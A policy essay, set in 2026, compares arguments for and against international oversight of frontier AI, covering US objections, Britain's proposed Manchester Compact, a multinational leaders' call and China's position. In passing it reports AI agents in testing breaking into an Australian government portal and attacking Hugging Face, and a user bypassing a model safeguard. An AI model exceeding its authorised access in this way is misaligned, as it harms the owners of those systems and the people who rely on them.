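"The American people's representatives will legislate and regulate on the American people's behalf," Kratsios told the Council, advising other governments to do the same for their own people (Anews' *US totally rejects’ any attempt to control ‘superintelligence* (2026)). The principle is that people should be able to remove whoever makes the rules that bind them. Americans can vote out a member of Congress, but not a UN official or the ambassadors of 192 other states. The principle matters more for AI because rules about it could restrict what people compute, publish and learn.

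Lawyers usually answer the sovereignty objection by arguing that a state exercises its sovereignty when it signs a treaty. The Permanent Court of International Justice said so in the *Wimbledon* case of 1923. In the United States, two-thirds of the Senate must consent to a treaty. The Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997, and international inspectors have visited private American chemical plants ever since. The UN also can't impose AI rules on the United States, because General Assembly resolutions on such matters don't bind states and the United States can veto Security Council resolutions.

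Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, replied to Kratsios in 2025 that it was "a misrepresentation" to say the UN was getting into AI regulation. He said that regulation stays with sovereign states and that the UN only provides places for them to cooperate (NBC News' *U.S. rejects international AI oversight at U.N. General Assembly*).

Kratsios said that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift towards global governance", according to dpa-AFX. Some international agreements have become much stricter over time. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, at first required countries to halve their use of the main ozone-destroying chemicals, but within five years its members had agreed to phase them out. A two-thirds majority can tighten the limits on chemicals the treaty already covers, and the decision binds the countries that voted against it. Voluntary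 standards can also become hard to refuse. The Basel Committee's rules on bank capital have no legal force, yet most major financial centres have adopted them.

So drift does happen, but whether it is bad depends on the results. The Montreal Protocol, which Ronald Reagan's administration supported, worked very well. A government that fears drift could ask for protection in the treaty's text, such as a clause requiring a state's consent before any new duty binds it.

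The sovereignty argument is weaker when harm crosses borders. When an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government portal, the Australians affected had no vote on how the United States regulates OpenAI. The principle that people should have a say over decisions that affect them supports some shared rules as well as national ones.

A defender can reply that Australia is free to pass its own laws or negotiate with Washington directly. That works only if the United States accepts other countries' laws when they apply to American companies, and it often doesn't. Vance complained about such laws in Paris. In August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital taxes and regulations he considered unfair to American technology companies. His administration also wants to override many American state laws on AI, even though state legislatures are more local than Congress. The best defence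 of that policy is that AI companies sell to a single national market, but the same argument would also support international oversight, because they sell to a single world market.

### Whether international bodies understand AI

The argument about competence is easier to defend for the Security Council than for the UN as a whole. The Stimson Center's *AI on the Agenda* observes that the Council's permanent membership still reflects the world of 1945 and that the UN designed many of its procedures "in an era of telegrams". A treaty can take years to negotiate and more years to amend, and AI is changing so fast that one with detailed technical limits might be out of date before it came into force.

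But the UN can hire or appoint people who understand AI, as any government must. Its scientific panel published an account of the Hugging Face attack about two months after it happened. National institutions are often slow too, as the long delay in defining reportable cyber incidents in the United States shows.

States could solve the problem of speed by agreeing on general duties in a treaty and letting a technical body update the details. Civil aviation works roughly like this. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, sets standards, and national regulators enforce them. A country that can't or won't follow a standard must say so. The American regulator checks whether other countries meet the standards, and airlines from a country that fails can't add new routes to the United States.

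This arrangement greatly weakens the competence argument but strengthens the sovereignty argument, because the faster a technical body can change the rules, the less say elected lawmakers have over each change. A government that raises both objections is asking for an international body that is quick and expert but has almost no discretion, which is probably impossible.

### The fear of central control

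In New Delhi, Kratsios said that obsessions with risk become excuses for central management and raise the danger of "tyrannical control". A body that decides who may train a powerful model would influence what billions of people can read, ask and build. If the body were global, anyone it treated unfairly would have nowhere else to go. The economist Bryan Caplan argued in *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008) that a world government would make totalitarian rule more likely to last. People under a dictatorship can now compare their lives with those in freer countries, and some can escape there, but neither would be possible under a single world government.

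The administration also has a more practical worry about who would write the rules. Its *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) complained that Chinese companies had tried to shape international standards for facial recognition and surveillance. They had in fact proposed such standards to the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency. Immediately after Kratsios spoke in 2025, China's vice foreign minister, Ma Zhaoxu, said that China wants the UN to play "a central role in AI governance", according to NBC News.

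These arguments weigh heavily against a world authority that licenses models, but they have very little force against a common definition of an AI incident or a shared way of measuring whether a model can hack, because neither gives anyone power to stop a model. Yoshua Bengio's proposals to the Council included both weak and strong measures, so a critic with good reason to fear a global licence could still accept much of what he proposed.

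National governments can also abuse control over AI. Roytburg (2026) reports in *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'* that Trump, in a post about the warnings of catastrophe, said his administration already had "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over AI companies, and singled out Anthropic's Dario Amodei. She adds that the Pentagon had earlier designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label it rarely gives any company, and that the administration had held up the release of the company's Mythos model. A company in dispute with its own government might welcome rules that several governments had to agree on.

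Companies can concentrate power too. António Guterres told the General Assembly in September 2026 that the world was seeing "an extraordinary transfer of power" from governments to a few corporations and individuals (Hendrix, *At the UN and in Washington, Leaders Clash on Approach to AI*, 2026). Bengio had given the Security Council a similar warning a year before, urging governments not to cede national sovereignty to companies or the models they deploy (United Nations, *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, 2025). If he is right, a government that refuses to cooperate on oversight may protect its sovereignty from the UN but lose some of it to a company.

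### Speculative risks and poorer countries

Kratsios argued in New Delhi that a focus on "safety and speculative risks" entrenches large companies and isolates developing countries. Rich countries often write rules as if everyone had auditors, lawyers and good records. A clinic with no doctor may gain more from an imperfect AI system than a London hospital would, so a delay could harm its patients more. Some leaders in poorer countries share the worry about excessive caution. Hendrix reports that Nigeria's vice-president, Kashim Shettima, told the General Assembly, "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia."

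But when Kratsios explained why developing countries were falling behind, he named two barriers they face in addition to those in rich countries: a lack of money for data centres, chips and power, and a lack of people with the skills to use AI well. Safety rules were not on that list. He also praised Trump for removing a barrier that the previous US administration had imposed without any UN involvement. That rule limited exports of AI technology and put countries such as India in a "second tier".

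Safety rules for frontier models would affect poorer countries mainly by delaying their access to new models, since nearly all the developers who have to comply are in the United States and China. That delay may matter, but requiring developers to report incidents would add very little to it.

Many poorer countries object instead to being left out of writing the rules. At the Security Council session, Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, the foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, objected to countries like hers becoming "mere recipients" of standards they had little part in shaping, according to The Straits Times. Common rules could still exclude these countries if rich countries wrote them. But Congo wouldn't have a say without common rules either, because American and Chinese companies would follow their own governments' rules, or none.

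### The American lead

Trump told the General Assembly, "Whoever wins, superintelligence wins," apparently meaning that the country that leads in AI will lead in everything else. MeriTalk reported that he said the United States was ahead of China "by a lot" and would stay ahead. The more serious version of this argument is that if both countries agreed to limits and only the United States kept to them, China could gain a military advantage that no later agreement would undo.

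This is a strong argument against a limit that nobody can check. It is much weaker against checkable limits on both countries, because those would slow China too. It also fits poorly with the claim of a large lead, since a country that is far ahead has more room to be careful. AISI's comparison put two Chinese open models four to seven months behind closed ones at hacking, which gives a rough idea of the size of the lead. A six-week delay that applied only to American companies would use up about a fifth to a third of such a lead. That is a real loss, but the United States would still be ahead.

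### Whether American oversight is enough

The United States has the most AI companies, so it is the easiest place to test the claim that each country can oversee its own.

Existing law covers a lot of misuse. Someone who uses AI to break into a hospital's computers has committed the same crime as someone who does it by hand. Existing law is less useful when people lose control of an AI. The main federal hacking statute punishes people who intentionally enter a computer without permission, and probably no one at OpenAI intended its agents to attack Hugging Face. Criminal law also applies mostly after the harm is done, which may be too late.

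In October 2023, President Joe Biden used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law, to get information in advance, requiring developers of the largest models to tell the government about their training and safety tests. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025. Biden's order suggests that existing powers can support more oversight than Trump's administration chooses to have.

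The Trump administration chose a voluntary agreement. On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). Trump called it "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court, NDTV Profit reported. The external auditor is a real addition to what most companies had before, but its value depends heavily on who picks and pays the auditor, as it did with the pollution auditors in Gujarat.

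Five days later Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to head a new "Super Intelligence Force", as Gizmodo reported in *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New ‘Super Intelligence’ Czar* (2026). Clayton already has access to what the intelligence agencies know about foreign AI and hacking, which could help the Force. But a president can't give a new body powers that Congress has not granted, so the Force alone cannot make a company delay a model release that existing law allows.

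CAISI, the federal testing centre, also depends on cooperation, because it tests developers' models under voluntary agreements. It began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. In 2025 the Commerce Department renamed it and also assigned it to guard American companies against burdensome foreign regulation. The United States has most of the frontier companies, but its testing body started with a smaller budget than Britain's. Congress allotted up to $10 million for CAISI's first full year, 2024. Britain started its equivalent in 2023 with £100 million, more than ten times as much, although the British economy is about an eighth the size. These are opening budgets, and the American figure leaves out related work at the National Security Agency and the Energy Department's laboratories.

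Congress has passed laws on some harms from AI, such as the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. It has considered bills on catastrophic risk but passed none. The binding American duties for frontier developers come from state laws, which the administration wants to replace. If national oversight is the alternative to international oversight, the United States has only a weak version so far.

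Better American laws would answer most of this objection, but a country with no frontier developer of its own would still rely on American and Chinese regulators to prevent accidents that might spread to it.

### What the administration accepts

Trump's dismissals of the danger go further than his government's policy. The AI Action Plan of 2025 stated that the most powerful AI systems might soon pose new national security risks, including cyberattacks and biological weapons. According to MeriTalk, Trump told the General Assembly in 2026 that the government would monitor the technology and use its law enforcement powers if necessary. Kratsios said in New Delhi that the public would not trust AI without policies, including some regulation, to protect the public's interests. He prefers to add rules for particular uses and industries to existing law.

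The administration also cooperates with other governments. It agreed with China on a channel for discussing serious AI incidents, and Andy Burnham announced an AI defence partnership between Britain and the United States, Hendrix reports. In 2025 Trump offered to lead an international effort to enforce the ban on biological weapons with an AI verification system, and hoped the UN could help. The system would check on weapons rather than on AI, but by proposing it Trump accepted that states may need to verify one another's promises about a catastrophic risk.

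The table compares the administration's policies with the main forms of oversight.

| Form of oversight | With other countries | At home |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing information | Accepts it, including at the UN | Clearinghouses for security flaws |
| Incident reporting | A channel with China for serious incidents | No federal duty specific to frontier AI |
| Common test standards | Supports industry-led standards for AI agents | Voluntary testing by CAISI |
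| Outside audits | No shared system | External auditors under the voluntary Accord |
| Licensing | Rejects a global regulator | No federal licence |
| Binding limits with verification | Rejects new global governance structures | No federal limits |

Much of the disagreement over weaker forms of oversight is therefore about the forum and whether duties are compulsory. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026) summarised Kratsios's proposal as governments building their own expertise and sharing best practices. To share useful results, they would have to measure the same things in the same way, which would already be a modest common standard.

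### Pax Silica and American exports

The administration offers partnerships built around American technology in place of global governance. The best known is Pax Silica, which the State Department launched in December 2025 with partners including Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and Israel. India joined in February 2026. Members cooperate on the AI supply chain, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres.

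At the second Pax Silica summit, in June 2026, Jacob Helberg, the State Department's under secretary for economic affairs, presented a Declaration on AI Opportunity. He said governments should not approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction". He contrasted "digital sovereignty", where a country tries to build and control every layer of its own AI, with "innovation sovereignty", the ability to contribute to the next breakthroughs (IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026)).

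In *The Digital Sovereignty Trap*, a State Department essay, Helberg (2026) made an economic case against UN proposals that each country should have an "irreducible minimum" of its own computers, data and models, with a multibillion-dollar fund to help pay for them. He argued that countries that duplicate AI others have already built will stay a generation behind, just as a company that copies an existing product enters a crowded market and loses its profits.

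Kratsios is probably right that few countries can build a competitive frontier model. But governments duplicate industries for security as well as profit. The United States set aside about $52 billion in 2022 to expand chipmaking and research at home, although Taiwan already made the most advanced chips more cheaply. A country that buys American AI also has to worry about supply. Kratsios told buyers in New Delhi that American companies would build the infrastructure and promised them "it's yours". He was glad to see earlier export limits repealed, but a later president could impose new ones.

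Kratsios also announced financing from American development agencies and a new World Bank fund, help for partner countries' own AI companies, and a Tech Prosperity Corps that would send technical volunteers abroad. These measures directly address the lack of money and skills he had identified. The UN's scientific panel and Global Dialogue have too little money to do the same. For a health ministry that wants working software next year, the American offer may well be better. But it has little to do with catastrophic risk, so a country could accept it and still want shared safety rules.

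### Other governments that object

Few governments object in formal votes. UN members unanimously endorsed the plans for the scientific panel in August 2025, according to Briefly. In February 2026 the General Assembly approved the panel's 40 members by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay, whose government is close to Trump's, voted against, while Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. An American diplomat called the panel "a significant overreach" and said that AI governance was not for the UN to dictate, the Associated Press reported.

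This objection misdescribes the panel's powers, because the panel only summarises evidence. It makes more sense as a worry that the panel's findings will eventually lead to rules. Lrytas notes that Guterres wants the panel to do for AI what the IPCC does for global warming. The IPCC doesn't prescribe policy either, but governments have built climate agreements on its findings. A month before the vote, Trump had ordered the United States to leave the IPCC. If a government expects a scientific body's findings to create pressure for rules it doesn't want, it has a reason to oppose the body at the start. But by opposing the panel, the United States will have less influence over how others summarise the evidence.

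Russia voted for the panel but objects to shared control. At a Security Council debate in December 2024, it warned against imposing rules led by the West, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Debates Use of Artificial Intelligence in Conflicts*. The Trump administration, by contrast, fears that China and other authoritarian states will shape the rules. The two governments can't both be right about who would dominate the same body, but each may be right that it would sometimes be outvoted. Russia's 2026 demand for consensus would protect it from that, because any state could then block a decision.

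Argentina's president, Javier Milei, objects to state control of AI at any level. According to Hendrix, he told the UN General Assembly that such control would give governments "the power to limit what others may create". His position is more consistent than the American one, because he doesn't have to explain why the US government can be trusted with a power that would be dangerous in the hands of the UN. But it gives him no way to address a risk that companies fail to control, unless courts and customers are enough.

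Milei also has an economic interest in opposing international oversight. He has courted AI companies by promising light regulation, and in October 2025 OpenAI and the energy company Sur Energy signed a letter of intent for an Argentine data centre project worth up to $25 billion. A country can attract developers with lighter regulation only while other countries' rules are stricter, and international oversight would make the rules more alike.

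## Governments that want common safety rules

Some governments want common safety rules mainly because they worry that when a country attracts AI companies with light regulation, other countries may share the danger without getting any of the investment. They believe a dangerous system built or released in one country can harm people in all the others, so even the best national rules cannot fully protect a country.

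### Harm that crosses borders

The OpenAI agent that got into an Australian government portal in 2026 is a small example. Australia couldn't have prevented the break-in by regulating the AI products sold there, because the agent was still in testing. An Australian review later found that the agent had not reached any sensitive personal data, according to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*.

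If one careless country can cause a global disaster, everyone's safety depends heavily on the least careful country. The economist Jack Hirshleifer called such situations "weakest-link" problems in 1983. Suppose ten countries each host a developer, and strict rules hold each country's chance of causing a global catastrophe to 1%. The total risk is then about 10%. If one of the ten has lax rules and a 10% chance, the total rises to about 18%, and the other nine can't bring it below 10% even if they eliminate their own risk.

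Ten is probably too many, though, because a few states host nearly all frontier developers. The United States had about 75% of the world's AI computing capacity in late 2025, China 15% and the European Union 5%, according to the Paris Peace Forum's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025). Good laws in the United States and China would therefore cover most of the danger without a treaty among 193 states.

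Because model development is concentrated in a few countries, common rules would probably need only a few members to work. But national rules alone would be enough only if those countries wanted strict ones. Use is also less concentrated than development, since people in any country can run an open-weight model. And as computing gets cheaper, more countries may host developers of dangerous models.

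Countries without a frontier developer can also lose access to AI because of a decision made elsewhere. In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after reports that someone had bypassed a safeguard. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone for 18 days, Biometric Update reports. Other governments had no say, and they might want common rules to protect them both from American models and from suddenly losing access to them.

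### How Britain changed its position

Britain has changed its position on common safety rules more than most governments have. It declined to sign the Paris summit's closing statement in February 2025 because it thought the text inadequate. Britain was not rejecting common rules, but it was doing little to bring them about. The governing Labour Party promised in its 2024 manifesto to introduce binding regulation for the few companies developing the most powerful models, but it still has not introduced a bill.

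Andy Burnham, who became prime minister in July 2026, told the UN General Assembly in September that he would put AI at the centre of Britain's 2027 G20 presidency. He wanted members to agree on common global principles and standards, according to B.T.'s *Storbritannien vil lede an i udviklingen af AI-standarder* (2026). He had told reporters that warnings from people who know AI had made him think again, though he did not want to be a "doom-monger". He thought Britain could be an "honest broker" because of AISI's expertise and its relationships with the EU, the United States and China, according to Stanciuc's *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (2026).

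On 30 November, Burnham went further and proposed the Manchester Compact, which he wants G20 leaders to agree in Manchester on 27–28 November 2027.

People around Burnham give different accounts of what changed his mind. enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, a Greek summary of reporting by Politico, says his allies credit a build-up of reports on AI's progress rather than one event. They also credit people who pressed the subject on him, including Prime Minister Mark Carney of Canada, President Emmanuel Macron of France and King Charles. Another source said the attack on the Department for Work and Pensions convinced him that things were getting serious. Liz Kendall, the technology secretary until that summer, said that before Burnham took office the government had discussed making AI the focus of the G20 presidency.

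The DWP attack is a weak reason for the Compact. Officials had only inferred that the attackers used AI, and the attack was a case of misuse, whereas Burnham proposed the Compact mainly out of concern that people could lose control of self-improving systems. The Hugging Face attack and AISI's letter to Burnham are more relevant. Both came after the Paris summit, so a government could reasonably have changed its view between 2025 and 2026.

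### The Manchester Compact

The proposal consists of four "guardrails", which the Prime Minister's Office described in about a sentence each. The table shows which forms of oversight they seem to imply.

| Guardrail | Forms of oversight it implies | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| AI does what people want, and people can tell when it goes wrong and step in | Common tests of whether people can control a model; possibly licensing | How much control is enough, and whether a developer must stop if a model fails |
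| Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly | Information sharing and incident reporting | What counts as an incident, the deadline, and who receives the report |
| Independent experts can check how developers manage risks | Outside audits | Who chooses and pays the experts, what access they get, and whether they check before training or before release |
| AI serves the public, for example in science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors | Possibly limits on who can use a model | Whether developers may still publish the weights of powerful models |

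The government has not said whether the Compact would be a treaty or a political declaration, and it has not proposed any capability thresholds or penalties. According to enikos.gr, Burnham and his team were still working on the four principles the weekend before he presented them to Parliament, which may explain some of the gaps.

The first guardrail is the most demanding. As with a strict licence, no developer could yet meet it if the G20 applied it literally. A useful rule would have to specify how often a model may fail to follow human instructions, and in which tests, but nobody has yet proposed a figure.

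The second guardrail would be much easier to turn into a rule. Governments could start from the deadlines and definitions in California's and New York's laws. The third is harder, because companies guard the information that evaluators most need.

### Britain's own laws

Britain has no general law on frontier AI. Developers voluntarily let AISI test their models, and they must obey general laws, such as those on data protection and equality. In September 2026, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for comprehensive AI legislation with stronger independent oversight. The government's reply on 20 November emphasised the role of existing regulators, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Ten days later, Burnham indicated that common international principles should come before more national legislation. He has set no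 timetable for an AI bill.

The government plans to pass a Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would toughen the rules for essential services such as energy and water, extend them to data centres, and require organisations to report serious attacks within 24 hours. Business Quarter notes that Burnham acknowledged the bill doesn't fully address the wider challenges of AI.

Putting the international agreement first has some advantages, because a British law passed now might need rewriting after a G20 deal, and a company could move work abroad to avoid it. National laws are insufficient if dangerous AI can cross borders, but they could still do some good. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so Britain could already require at least one frontier developer to report incidents and give independent experts access. Britain is asking other governments to accept duties it has not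 imposed on its own companies, and such a law would show them what the second and third guardrails mean in practice.

### The call for control of frontier AI

The broadest statement in favour of common rules was *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched it on 21 September with the support of 22 leaders from 20 countries, according to the Finnish president's office (*Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri*, 2026). The signatories included the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, South Africa and Kenya, and the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen.

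The leaders made three requests, which Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* sets out:

- Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, including mandatory tests before release and independent evaluations with enough access to assess the risks.
- Governments should coordinate their standards and share reports of serious incidents, and countries in every region should have access to the expertise needed to evaluate models.
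- UN members should explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring governments together when AI crosses defined capability thresholds.

They did not ask anyone to slow down or stop research. The call binds nobody, and it leaves the thresholds undefined.

Stubb himself prefers a UN body like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities. But he wanted to keep other options open so that people wouldn't reject the idea just because the UN was involved, according to DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”*. Støre hoped that the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, and Britain's G20 presidency would take up the subject, because both groups are more focused than the UN.

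The United States, China, Britain and France were not among the first signatories. Britain's absence is surprising, since the guardrails that Burnham proposed ten weeks later have a lot in common with the call. At the time of the call, he was about to meet Trump for the first time as prime minister and had promised to reassure him that Britain's approach would be measured, so he may not have wanted to endorse a UN institution that week.

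### France, the EU, Canada and the UN secretary-general

France based its case for a Security Council meeting on the incidents of summer 2026 and on the way AI spreads dangerous expertise. The argument about expertise fits the Council's past work well. Resolution 1540 (2004) required every UN member to pass laws against non-state groups acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. A similar resolution could require every state to make AI developers guard against that kind of misuse, without years of treaty negotiations. But the United States could veto such a resolution, so it has little chance for now.

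France previously favored lighter rules for frontier developers. In November 2023, during negotiations over the EU's AI Act, France, Germany and Italy proposed codes of conduct for general-purpose models instead of binding rules with penalties. France is home to Mistral AI, one of Europe's few developers of such models. By September 2026, Macron was pressing the UN General Assembly for stronger controls, according to Aguirre's *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (2026).

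The EU is in a different position because its own law on powerful models is already binding. If other countries adopted similar duties, European companies would be at less of a disadvantage, so the EU has an economic reason as well as a safety reason to want common standards. By signing the call, von der Leyen also backed exploring a UN institution. But France, Italy and Poland were missing from the list of signatories at the launch.

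Canada's position is close to the EU's, but it has passed less legislation to support it. At a meeting of Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen in November 2026, Carney called the lack of global governance an "enormous risk" and said "it is past time" to develop international frameworks, Daily Sabah reported. He did not specify what they should contain. Canada's broad AI bill died in January 2025, when the parliamentary session ended.

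António Guterres has supported an international agency for longer than most national leaders. In June 2023 he said he favoured one modelled on the IAEA, but that only member states could create it. In September 2026 he welcomed the 22 leaders' call and endorsed its proposal for an institution that would build on existing international mechanisms. In his farewell address to the General Assembly, he also asked for "responsible pacing" of AI, which goes beyond what the leaders requested. His term ends on 31 December 2026, so his proposals depend on his successor and on member states. The General Assembly plans an informal meeting on AI for 15 December, ahead of the next Global Dialogue in May 2027.

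These governments therefore agree on testing, transparency and incident reports, but they agree less on who should be in charge. Guterres and Stubb want a UN institution, while Britain is working through the G20 and has not proposed a new UN body. France went to the Security Council, the only UN body that can impose duties on every state, but did not sign a call to explore creating another.

These governments disagree less openly about whether the rules should be binding, because most haven't said what they want. Only the EU already has its own binding rules on frontier models. The 22 leaders want mandatory tests but have not said who would make them mandatory. The EU, Britain and the United States have already signed one binding treaty on AI, the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, in September 2024, but it is mainly about human rights and democracy and leaves out national security.

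### The G20 before and after Miami

The G20 has 19 member countries, the EU and the African Union. It cannot compel its members to act. It normally works by consensus, so the United States, China, Russia and Argentina could each block a common text. Members sometimes go ahead without consensus. In November 2025, the United States boycotted the Johannesburg summit, and the other leaders adopted a declaration over its objections. But a compact without the United States would leave out most frontier developers.

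The United States, as G20 host for 2026, used the process to argue against what Burnham now wants. Stan's *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI* (2026) reports that at a meeting in North Carolina on 1 September, the United States pressed the other members not to create new bodies to govern AI, while Canada signalled it would argue for balancing innovation with public trust and safety.

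The leaders' summit in Miami is due later in December 2026. The British government said AISI would publish details of proposed international standards before then, but there was no sign of them by 4 December. On 3 December, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, still spoke of standards that Britain would develop with India and other countries (Asianet Newsable's *UK to Work With India on Developing International AI Safety Standards*). Andrew Strait, who worked at AISI until August, said fully formed standards would take years to develop and expected AISI to publish something less complete.

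The G20 leaders therefore have no British standards to consider yet, and they may do little with them in Miami. enikos.gr reports that officials expect no separate session on AI and that the war in Ukraine will dominate. British officials plan to promote the four guardrails in private conversations instead. Jonathan Black, who used to negotiate for British prime ministers at the G20, expects detailed talks only in 2027, with meetings up to March outlining what leaders will try to agree.

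Burnham himself told MPs that November 2027 would be too late to agree on safeguards. The hacking tasks that AI systems can finish alone will be about five times as long by then if their length keeps doubling every five months. Standards based on today's models could be out of date before the leaders sign them.

AISI can build on the network of government testing bodies it already belongs to, whose ten members include the United States, the EU, France, Canada and Japan. In July 2026 the network completed its first guidance on how to evaluate advanced AI, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). American participation suggests that the US government can accept shared methods of measurement. But China is not a member, and it is harder for governments to agree on how much danger to allow than on how to measure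 it.

Burnham hopes to repeat what Gordon Brown did as host of the G20 in 2009, enikos.gr reports. After the financial crisis, G20 leaders created the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial rules. Its standards are not legally binding, but members promise to follow them and review one another's progress. A similar body for AI could be useful without a treaty. But Brown had an easier task, because the crisis had already hit every member's economy and many members had large banks of their own to regulate. Most G20 members have no frontier AI developer, and the United States, which has the most, opposes any new body.

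### Critics on both sides

Critics who want stronger action think these plans are too vague or too slow. Tim Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer who chairs a parliamentary group on AI, said the four guardrails need much more work. A Labour MP told Politico that neither the Chinese nor the US government knew what Britain wanted from the G20. Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against dangerous AI, called the September statements welcome but insufficient. He wants every country to license AI systems before development and release, hold executives criminally liable for serious harm, halt recursive self-improvement, and bar companies that break safety rules from its market.

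Exclusion from the market is the most useful of these ideas for countries with no frontier developer, because it doesn't require American consent. It would work best for a large market such as the EU. A small country that threatened to ban a model might lose more than the developer would. Exclusion also wouldn't protect a country from a system that escaped during testing abroad, unless the threat of losing customers led companies to change how they test.

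Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a German civil rights group, objects that a global agreement would take years to negotiate while companies carried on. He wants the EU and the United States to enforce the laws they already have, with prison for executives or fines in the billions, according to cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*. He is right that enforcement could start sooner. But hacking laws usually require intent, so they would be of little use against executives.

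Critics have a reason to be impatient, given past promises. In May 2024, 27 governments and the EU agreed in Seoul to work out shared thresholds for unacceptable AI risks (Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*). More than two years later, the 22 leaders again discussed thresholds without naming any.

American officials have the opposite fear, that modest standards are a first step towards global regulation. The British plan gives them some grounds for this. According to enikos.gr, some in the British government see two stages, starting with standards that AI companies could largely supervise themselves, perhaps followed by a formal global agreement on regulation. Stan adds that governments use even non-binding G20 wording as a reference point when they act at home.

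Because the G20 works by consensus, the United States could accept the first stage and refuse the second. That would protect it from a treaty it didn't want. But the EU or Canada could still write the agreed standards into its own law, and American companies would have to follow them to sell their models there.

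## China and developing countries

A government can want international rules for AI without expecting a catastrophe. It may want cheaper access to the technology, an equal say with richer states, or limits on what a stronger rival can do. A treaty that deals only with loss of control would give such a government little of what it wants. China has all these aims and is also concerned about safety, while most developing countries put access first.

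### China's position

President Xi Jinping set out China's position in full in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, in *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*. He called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI "always under human control". He asked countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept", a phrase Beijing uses to criticize measures such as American limits on chip exports. He also wanted help for poorer countries and a global framework based on consensus, with an important role for the UN.

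Near the end of the Chinese text, Xi said that the faster AI advances, the sooner countries must improve their measures against loss of control. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies believes this was his first known reference to losing control of AI specifically. But she notes in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* that "control" has several meanings in Chinese policy, including political control and a preference for domestic technology. She isn't sure China's leaders share the worry about misalignment.

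Ambassador Fu Cong made a similar case to the Security Council that September. According to dpa-AFX, he argued that when powerful states form exclusive technology groups, technical standards split and systems stop working together, which endangers everyone. He wanted technology giants to submit to legal regulation and public oversight. He also said each state has the right to choose its own AI products, according to the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa. The Hong Kong news service etnet reported that he said humans must keep the final decision in military uses.

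These positions are consistent if it is the state that keeps AI under control. Each government then decides how to regulate AI at home and whose technology to buy. Development makes a country less dependent on others, so Beijing treats attempts to block its development as a threat to its security. In *Remarks by Sun Xiaobo, Coordinator for Artificial Intelligence Affairs* (2026), Sun, a foreign ministry official, compared development and security to the two wings of a bird.

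The weakest part of this reasoning is the claim that export controls are a safety problem. A commentary on the Korean site OhmyNews says China's latest AI safety framework lists supply cuts caused by export controls among the risks inherent in AI. The first version, from 2024, had a similar entry. A chip shortage could disrupt services that depend on AI, but it could also slow the development of a dangerous model. Fu's point about standards is better, because countries that measure and report AI incidents differently can't easily warn one another.

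China has made many proposals for global governance, but they contain few binding duties. In 2024, the UN General Assembly adopted by consensus China's resolution on helping countries build AI skills. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries, including Russia, Indonesia and Pakistan, signed an agreement to found the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai, according to MGR Online's *สี จิ้นผิง" จับมือ 29 ประเทศตั้งองค์กรความร่วมมือ AI โลก*. The signatories make up about 15% of the UN's members. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China told DigiChina that WAICO is a deliberate counterweight to Western-led bodies. WAICO also fits awkwardly with China's view that the UN should be the main channel for AI governance.

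China may be open to a narrower agreement on weapons. In March 2026 Fu told the Security Council that AI, gene editing and synthetic biology could help people spread weapons of mass destruction, and asked for global frameworks to regulate them. He supported Resolution 1540, the Council's existing rules on such weapons, according to People's Daily's *China calls for global cooperation on non-proliferation* (2026). But in the same statement he opposed the "abuse of export controls", so China would probably resist an agreement that relied on restricting its access to technology.

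### What China's rules cover

China regulates AI more heavily than the United States does, but mostly for reasons other than catastrophe.

| Measure | Legal force | Main subject | Treatment of catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules on recommendation algorithms (2022) and synthetic media (2023) | Binding | What people see online, and faked content | Very little |
| Interim measures on generative AI (2023) | Binding | Services offered to the public in China | Very little |
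| Labelling rules (2025) | Binding | Marking AI-generated content | None |
| Policy on AI agents (May 2026) | Government policy | Detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents | Names "operational loss of control" |
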